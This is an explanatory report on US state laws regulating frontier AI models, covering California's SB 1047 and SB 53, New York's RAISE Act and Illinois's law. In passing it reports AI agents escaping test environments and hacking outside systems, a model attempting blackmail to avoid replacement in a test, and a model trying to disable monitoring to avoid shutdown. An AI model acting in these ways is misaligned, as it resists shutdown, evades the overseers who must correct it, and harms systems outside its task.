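# State laws on frontier AI models in the United States: the dispute between safety advocates and industry opponents

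## What is being regulated, and why by states?

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states have tried to regulate the few companies that build the most capable AI models. California and New York enacted such laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The laws require the largest of these companies to publish a plan for handling severe risks, describe the risks of each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. Supporters consider these requirements the minimum for a technology that might help someone build a weapon or disable a power grid. Opponents argue that the industry is national and needs a single national standard, and that the cost of complying with several states' laws will outweigh the protection they provide.

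### Frontier models and the work before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, gives large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as the typical case. Because the same model can draft a contract, repair a program or explain a laboratory procedure, its maker (the frontier developer) cannot list every use in advance. Most state laws therefore identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

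Developers first train a model by having computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Staff and sometimes outside experts then test the model for dangerous abilities. Engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, and managers decide whether to release it. These stages overlap, and a company may use a model internally well before the public can. Testing carries its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped OpenAI's test environments and hacked outside systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the resulting lawsuit.

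A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how it behaves in ordinary use. Before the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. By Anthropic's account, the plans written with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Graders scored only the written plans, and nobody knows how many participants could have carried one out.

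A company responds to such a result according to its safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks that some bills call a safety and security protocol. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets levels of protection based on a model's capabilities. After the weapons trial and related tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the next level of protection. It released the model with tighter security around the weights and filters for weapons-related requests.

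The public learned all this from a transparency report, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's uses, limits and risk assessments. Companies usually call it a system card or model card. The one for Claude Opus 4 included unflattering findings, including that in a fictional test scenario the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. But Anthropic had chosen the tests, set the thresholds and decided what to publish, and in May 2025 no state law on frontier models required it to do any of this.

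### Which harms, and which not

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. Every US bill in the comparison covers two dangers, a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human control. California's 2025 law, SB 53, added a third, loss of control, in which a model acts outside its developer's authority in ways the developer cannot readily stop. The final New York and Illinois texts include it too. All three laws limit the term "catastrophic risk" to events with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

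The evidence for these dangers is strongest for cyberattacks. CSIS describes how Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 after reports that the model could on its own find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. The public evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from trials like the one above.

Most state AI laws regulate particular uses of AI, often regardless of the model's size. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, distinguishes rules on catastrophe from rules on how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI. California, for instance, has a law on companion chatbots, Colorado passed one in 2024 on algorithmic discrimination, and privacy statutes govern the personal data that AI systems collect. The person harmed in such cases is usually identifiable, such as a child or a rejected job applicant.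 Frontier laws, by contrast, apply to a handful of developers and concern events that are rare or have never happened.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned Congress of a "patchwork" of state rules in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. He counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills, a number that appears often in the debate. The count is a fair measure of legislative activity, but only a small fraction of those bills concerned frontier models. A developer's burden under the frontier laws depends on how far three statutes differ, which the count does not measure.

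### Promises before laws

Governments first tried to get companies to adopt these practices voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; CSIS put the number of signatories at 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The last promise went further than any state law enacted so far. But no regulator could enforce the commitments, and they did not protect whistleblowers, the workers who report danger or lawbreaking at their employer.

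Companies' record on these promises has since been mixed. CSIS cites a tracker by Project Midas that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul promises and every other leading developer a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The count of firms is more informative than the letter grades, because the grades depend on the graders' own criteria and the institute campaigns for stricter rules. Oxford researchers, however, found that the companies' published frameworks already matched much of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The promises changed what companies put in writing, but each company could still decide whether to follow its plan or quietly rewrite it.

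State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the first major frontier bill, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, so the state bills were not simply a response to any failure at Seoul. The voluntary schemes did supply the content of the milder bills that came later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 bills concentrated on transparency partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, and dropped its provisions on developer liability. CSIS similarly concludes that the proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice. Much of what these laws add is a penalty for breaking promises that companies had already made.

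### Why states

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024), published while SB 1047 was pending, argued for state action on the grounds that federal lawmakers had produced nothing despite many bills and hearings, and a California law needed only to improve on that. States have filled such gaps before, and Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, calls them "regulators of first resort" for new technologies on which Congress moves slowly. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said in remarks printed by the Daily Herald that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation."

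California had a further reason to regulate, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois are large markets, and a developer that wants customers in Chicago has to follow Illinois law wherever its engineers work. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that, because developers release the same models nationwide, the three states' broadly similar laws amount to a de facto national standard.

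Opponents object to that reach. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. In their view, congressional inaction does not give states authority to pass sweeping laws of their own. Their argument is partly about constitutional limits on how far states can burden interstate commerce and partly about good policy, so a court could reject the legal claim without refuting the policy one.

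### From bill to enforcement

A state bill starts with a legislator in one of two chambers. A committee holds hearings and can amend the bill or decline to advance it. If the committee approves it, the full chamber votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. Both must pass the same text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislators can override a veto with a large majority. California requires two thirds of each chamber, and its legislature last overrode a veto more than forty years ago.

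Bills can change substantially during this process. According to CSIS, a requirement for outside evaluation was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. In New York, the governor can negotiate changes after the legislature has voted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. Work on legislation can also continue after a veto. After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a group of scholars to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report recommended transparency and whistleblower protection, both of which are in SB 53.

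A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces these laws and can investigate a company, subpoena documents and sue. In Illinois only the attorney general may enforce the frontier law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California has sued OpenAI over the summer's hacks, and the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

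A federal law could displace these state laws through preemption. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and Congress can decide how much room to leave the states. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states demand more, while a "ceiling" overrides stricter state rules. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, ABC News found no sign that the administration had taken any state to court or withheld grants over AI laws.

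### Timeline

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Seoul commitments.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, and Newsom's expert group publishes its report.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate strikes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
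- December 11, 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: The RAISE amendment becomes law, and the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump asks developers for voluntary early access to new models, an order that Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes as lighter than an earlier version.
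- June 4, 2026: A bipartisan House draft proposes to preempt state laws for three years.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signs SB 315, as Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports.
- July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would set a single national standard.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI's agents break into outside systems, among them the AI platform Hugging Face.
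- September 14, 2026: News emerges of a Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- November 16, 2026: California sues OpenAI.
- December 2026: SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force; the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

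### The camps

Safety advocates want enforceable duties soon, from whichever government will impose them. They include researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who supported SB 1047, along with nonprofits and state legislators. Industry opponents include investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, several large developers and free-market scholars such as Thierer. They and the Trump administration prefer one light national rule.

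Many people and companies fit neither description. OpenAI advocated licensing for frontier models in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later. Anthropic, which would have to obey any such law, published a draft transparency law for legislators to copy. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Republicans in Illinois joined Democrats in a nearly unanimous vote for SB 315, despite the president's order. Even the White House wavered after Mythos, when Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's senior economic advisers, spoke of requiring models with security implications to go through a process before release, but the order Trump eventually signed made participation voluntary.

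Preemption divides people along different lines again. A safety group complained that the June House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the draft's two sponsors, later backed the FRONTIER Act. According to the summary on Capitol Releases, the bill combines independent audits, which many safety advocates want, with the uniform national standard that the industry has asked for.

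## What did California's SB 1047 propose, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. No state law on frontier models does this today. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its sponsors, the advocacy groups that promoted it from outside the legislature, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislators rewrote much of the bill over the next seven months, and some of the best-known criticisms concern wording they removed before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom.

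### What the final text required

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both chambers passed, applied to "covered models", meaning those that took more than 10^26 operations to train at a cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new one only if the extra training used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, but only legislators could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the required compute, so the bill was written for models that did not yet exist.

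SB 1047's duties concerned "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

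The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a covered model and to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The attorney general could ask for the full text. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model, or versions that others made from it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The state would not approve the protocol or choose the tests.

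The bill would also have required the developer, before training began, to have security against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any derivatives under its control. Critics called the shutdown capability a kill switch, but the requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

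After training, the bill would have required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it, even internally, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, roughly the precautions a sensible person would take in the same position. In judging it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

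The bill would have required each developer, from January 1, 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill would also have protected workers from retaliation for telling the state about violations or dangers.

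SB 1047 would also have required companies that operate large computing clusters to vet any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. The companies would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether it meant to train such a model. They would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing.

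The attorney general could sue over any violation. If a violation from 2026 onward caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty could be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, as well as court orders even if no harm had occurred.

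### How the bill changed

The bill originally included a "limited duty exemption", which spared developers most of its requirements if they could give reasonable assurance that their model had no hazardous capability. But they had to determine this before training the model, and the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee accepted the point and removed the exemption in June. This made the bill broader, since even large models that turned out to be harmless would need a protocol and a risk assessment.

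Most of the later changes softened the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the August changes, and Pluribus News also reports the limit on civil penalties. The table compares the June and July versions with the enrolled bill.

| Subject | June and July 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
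| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency issues audit rules and guidance, which a nine-member board must approve |
| Outside audits | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, a yearly audit without a certificate |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |
| Large civil penalties | Possible before any harm, according to Anthropic | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
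| Fine-tuning another company's model | New developer responsible above 3×10^25 operations | The same, if the work also costs over $10 million |
| Prices for models and computing | Public, uniform price lists | No such rule |

Anthropic influenced many of these changes. In its letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as written but offered its support if legislators made a long list of amendments. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core," which was that every large developer should have a protocol, be honest about it, and have a reason to make it work. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety framework, and found many ambiguities the first time it applied the framework to a product. It argued that a new state agency with no experience of building models might require the wrong precautions.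 It proposed that companies write their own protocols and share liability if a poor one led to a catastrophe.

Four weeks later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain of this. Its concerns included that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred, that the rules for auditors were complicated, and that legislators had kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. But it judged the burden feasible for companies like itself. That judgment carries some weight because Anthropic would have had to comply, but it already had a framework of the required kind and so faced less new work than a competitor without one.

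The bill passed both houses by comfortable majorities, though with more opposition than in the spring. The Senate passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the final text on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill. Two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, perhaps because members changed or added votes after the first count.

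### The case for the bill

Supporters presented SB 1047 as a way to enforce commitments that AI companies had already made. The largest developers had promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the bill would have let the state sue a company that did not. The Assembly committee called basic risk assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

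Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, made the fullest reply to the bill's critics in Congress. Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that it makes no sense to wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it, especially when each generation of models is more capable than the last. Gandhi pointed to early signs of danger, such as a study in which researchers used GPT-4 to build a system with rudimentary hacking skills, and cited a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported the bill. Few of those voters can have known the bill's details, so the figure mostly reflects a general wish for regulation. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, urged Newsom to sign the bill, as did some employees of the AI companies.

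Wiener conceded that Congress would have been the better place for such a law. In LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill*, he said he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, and called Congress paralyzed. The enrolled text did not apply where it conflicted with federal law, so a later act of Congress could have replaced it.

### The case against

Opposition to the bill extended beyond OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and business associations to the nonprofit Mozilla and eight California Democrats in the US House. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research.

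These opponents made different arguments. OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to a state, rather than the federal government, regulating AI. It wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the company had not criticized "a single provision" of the bill. This was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the new board only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters.

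In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don’t exist". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar objection in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy, that there was little evidence of mass-casualty risk from advanced models, and that the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Gandhi answered that the federal standards body NIST had released guidance in July and that the bill did not make following it compulsory. The enrolled text supports the second point, since it required developers only to "consider" such guidance. Neither point solves the problem that nobody had a reliable test for whether a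 model could help cause a catastrophe.

#### Liability for what others do

Lofgren also wrote that the bill would make a developer liable when someone else misused its model. Under the final text, however, a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its own duties, in most cases by failing to take reasonable care. The large penalties would have applied only if that violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

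However, the bill would have increased developers' legal exposure. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that software companies usually limit their liability by contract. SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted or waived liability for violating the bill.

Whether that was fair depends on how much control a developer has over its model's later use. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts do not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which could not have prevented the attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. The argument is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but much weaker for one that anyone can download and retrain.

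#### Open-weight models and derivatives

Some developers, including Meta, publish the weights of their models so that anyone can run and modify them. Smaller companies and universities depend on these open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but wanted it improved to avoid harming the open-source community. Lofgren expected developers to stop publishing weights, and thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

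The worry about the shutdown switch was misplaced because the enrolled bill explicitly limited the shutdown duty to models within the original developer's control, as Gandhi noted in reply.

The duty to prevent harm from derivatives was a more serious problem. A developer had to consider what others might turn its model into, and could not release it if the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee this. It compared the 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) reportedly used to train GPT-4 with the roughly 200,000 that, by OpenAI's account, were enough to begin changing a model's behavior. That is about one part in 65 million. The bill left the original developer responsible even for fine-tuning that used almost a third of the original computing power. If safeguards can be removed with so little training, the developer of a dangerous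 model might have had no lawful way to publish its weights. Supporters could reasonably answer that such a model should stay unpublished, but that is a restriction on open models, which Gandhi's letter played down.

The August amendments added to the confusion. Read literally, the final definitions excluded a copy of a covered model fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which counted as neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it affected the cheap modifications that worried people most.

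In a letter written after the amendments, Lofgren and a House colleague, Anna Eshoo, also made the practical objection that a derivative published in another state would reach Californians over the internet anyway (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They credited Wiener with great improvements but still opposed the bill.

#### Startups

The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this would not protect startups, because many AI startups had raised more than that to train their models, but a company that raises $100 million seldom spends all of it on one training run. The bill's definition of a developer covered only those who trained a model above the thresholds or fine-tuned one heavily, which does not support the firm's claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The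 firm was right that fine-tuning had no minimum cost at the time, as the $10 million minimum came two weeks later.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that startups organized by Y Combinator, which funds and trains founders, warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim was based on a requirement to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a willful falsehood, so an honest failure to foresee misuse would not have been a crime. Andreessen Horowitz argued more convincingly that executives who had to swear to vague predictions would follow their lawyers' advice and list every conceivable danger, making the documents useless. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty but still required the predictions.

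Startups could still have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped publishing model weights, though that harm is hard to estimate. Lofgren's best evidence was Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe because of European rules. Wiener's best evidence was that companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy and net neutrality laws, but had stayed.

### The veto

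Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) attributes the veto to urging from a mixed group of critics, including the eight House Democrats. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom nevertheless conceded much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His stated objections were to the bill's design.

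Newsom objected most prominently to regulating models by size. A bill that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The bill did have this weakness. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, and the Assembly committee had noted in June that changing the floor might require new legislation. But this was a reason to extend the bill, which most of its opponents thought already covered too much. A lower floor would have brought in the startups and open-weight developers they wanted to protect. Newsom also did not name a small model that posed a comparable danger.

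Newsom wanted to judge a system by its actual risks, whatever its size or cost. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This is the weakest of his three reasons. Those questions matter for an AI system that screens job applicants or handles medical records, but much less for a general-purpose model that might help someone make a weapon, because the danger comes from what the model can do, and someone could misuse it at home. His objection that strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system was stronger. After the limited duty exemption was removed, the bill required a developer to write a protocol and pay for audits even if its model was harmless.

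Newsom also demanded regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024 the evidence was thin. Even Anthropic wrote in July that most current systems could not yet cause catastrophic harm, although it expected a serious potential for misuse in as little as one to three years. But the companies held much of the relevant evidence, and the bill would have required them to run tests, record the results and report their assessments to the attorney general. It was awkward for Newsom to wait for better evidence while rejecting a way to collect it. Anthropic's forecast has held up fairly well, since its weapons trial with Claude Opus 4 came less than a year later.

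Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the protocol fairly well but omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the part of the bill that could have kept a product from being released.

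### The same threshold a year later

On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which drew on the expert report that followed the veto. Like SB 1047, SB 53 defines frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It drops the $100 million training-cost threshold but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 therefore also leaves out the small, specialized models that SB 1047 would not have covered, and it exempts a small company from most of the duties even if its model is dangerous. Newsom's objection to regulating by size applies at least as strongly to SB 53 as to SB 1047.

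The best defense of Newsom's change of position is that much less now depends on the threshold. Under SB 1047, a developer above it might have had to keep a model off the market, and could have faced penalties in the tens of millions of dollars if its carelessness led to harm. Under SB 53, it mainly has to publish documents and report incidents, so a misplaced threshold burdens a harmless developer less. But the lighter requirements don't address the false sense of security, because the public is no better protected against a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

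## What does California's SB 53 require?

SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report a narrow set of serious incidents to the state. Developers decide almost everything in the plan. Much of the law's design comes from the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047.

### The expert report

Newsom gave the job to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard for the bill's other critics to claim that the group was acting for its supporters. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on June 17. The Governor of California (2025) described the aim as an "empirical, science-based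 trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which is close to the wording of the veto message.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes no position on any bill. It sums up its approach as "trust but verify". Because developers know more about their models than anyone else, it argues, the state should have them publish what they know, and outsiders should be able to check it. As evidence that voluntary disclosure was patchy, the report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they make public. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce them and 15 percent for a model's effects once people are using it.

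Newsom had asked for evidence, and the authors argued that policymakers should count tests, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. In one test they cited, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable monitoring 5 percent of the time when testers led it to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down. The authors added that such results probably did not show immediate danger. But if such tests count as evidence, some of the evidence Newsom had asked for already existed.

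Until the report appeared, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing project. On July 8 Senator Wiener added provisions on safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. In a letter printed by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the bill's sponsors matched four parts of the new text to the report's recommendations, and the match is fairly close. The four parts are published safety protocols, the results of tests before release, incident reporting that is mandatory for developers and optional for the public, and protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

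The final law adopted less of the "verify" half of the formula. It protects whistleblowers, but it does not provide for outside evaluation of models or legal protection for the independent researchers who do it, both of which the report favored. The law also leaves out training data and the effects of models in use, where the report also favored more openness.

### The framework and the duty to follow it

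AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law puts its main duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on their websites a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. It must explain which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the developer checks for them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover safeguards against the risks the developer finds, the security of unreleased weights, and the response to an incident. Another subject is how the developer handles risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model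 gets around the company's oversight. The remaining subjects are recognized standards, internal governance, and revisions to the framework.

Because the law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, the attorney general can sue if the developer breaks a promise in it, even one that went well beyond what the state could have demanded.

A developer can still change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require advance notice, so on a literal reading, a developer could loosen a safeguard and operate under the looser rule for several weeks before the public learned of it.

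### Reports on released and unreleased models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, state how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to fulfill its framework. Developers can include this information in a system card instead of publishing a separate report.

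A model can also be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. This reporting rule does not itself require an assessment, but the developer's framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

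Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

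### What counts as a critical safety incident

The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- actual "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- a "loss of control of a frontier model" that kills or physically injures someone
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

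The first three cases cover only incidents that have already killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm (more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage). A developer therefore has no duty to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights until the theft leads to an injury. It also has no duty to report a model that escapes its control and damages only computers, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion or the model also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

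Deception is the only one of the four that can give the state an early warning. But the developer is the first to judge whether the deception "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that also includes a theft of weights that damages property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

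The office and the attorney general may share reports with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027, the office must give legislators and the governor a yearly summary without company names. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so Californians may never learn which developer had an incident. The office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

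### A year in the life of an invented developer

Suppose a fictional company, Larkspur, had $800 million in revenue in 2025 and had already trained a frontier model when the law took effect. Its first year under the law might look like this.

| Date | What happens | What Larkspur owes | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Its safety framework | The public, on Larkspur's website |
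| April 1 | Staff have used a new, unreleased model for three months | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| May 12 | Larkspur releases the model | A transparency report, that day at the latest | The public |
| June 1 | Larkspur makes a material change to its testing rules | The new framework and a justification, by July 1 | The public |
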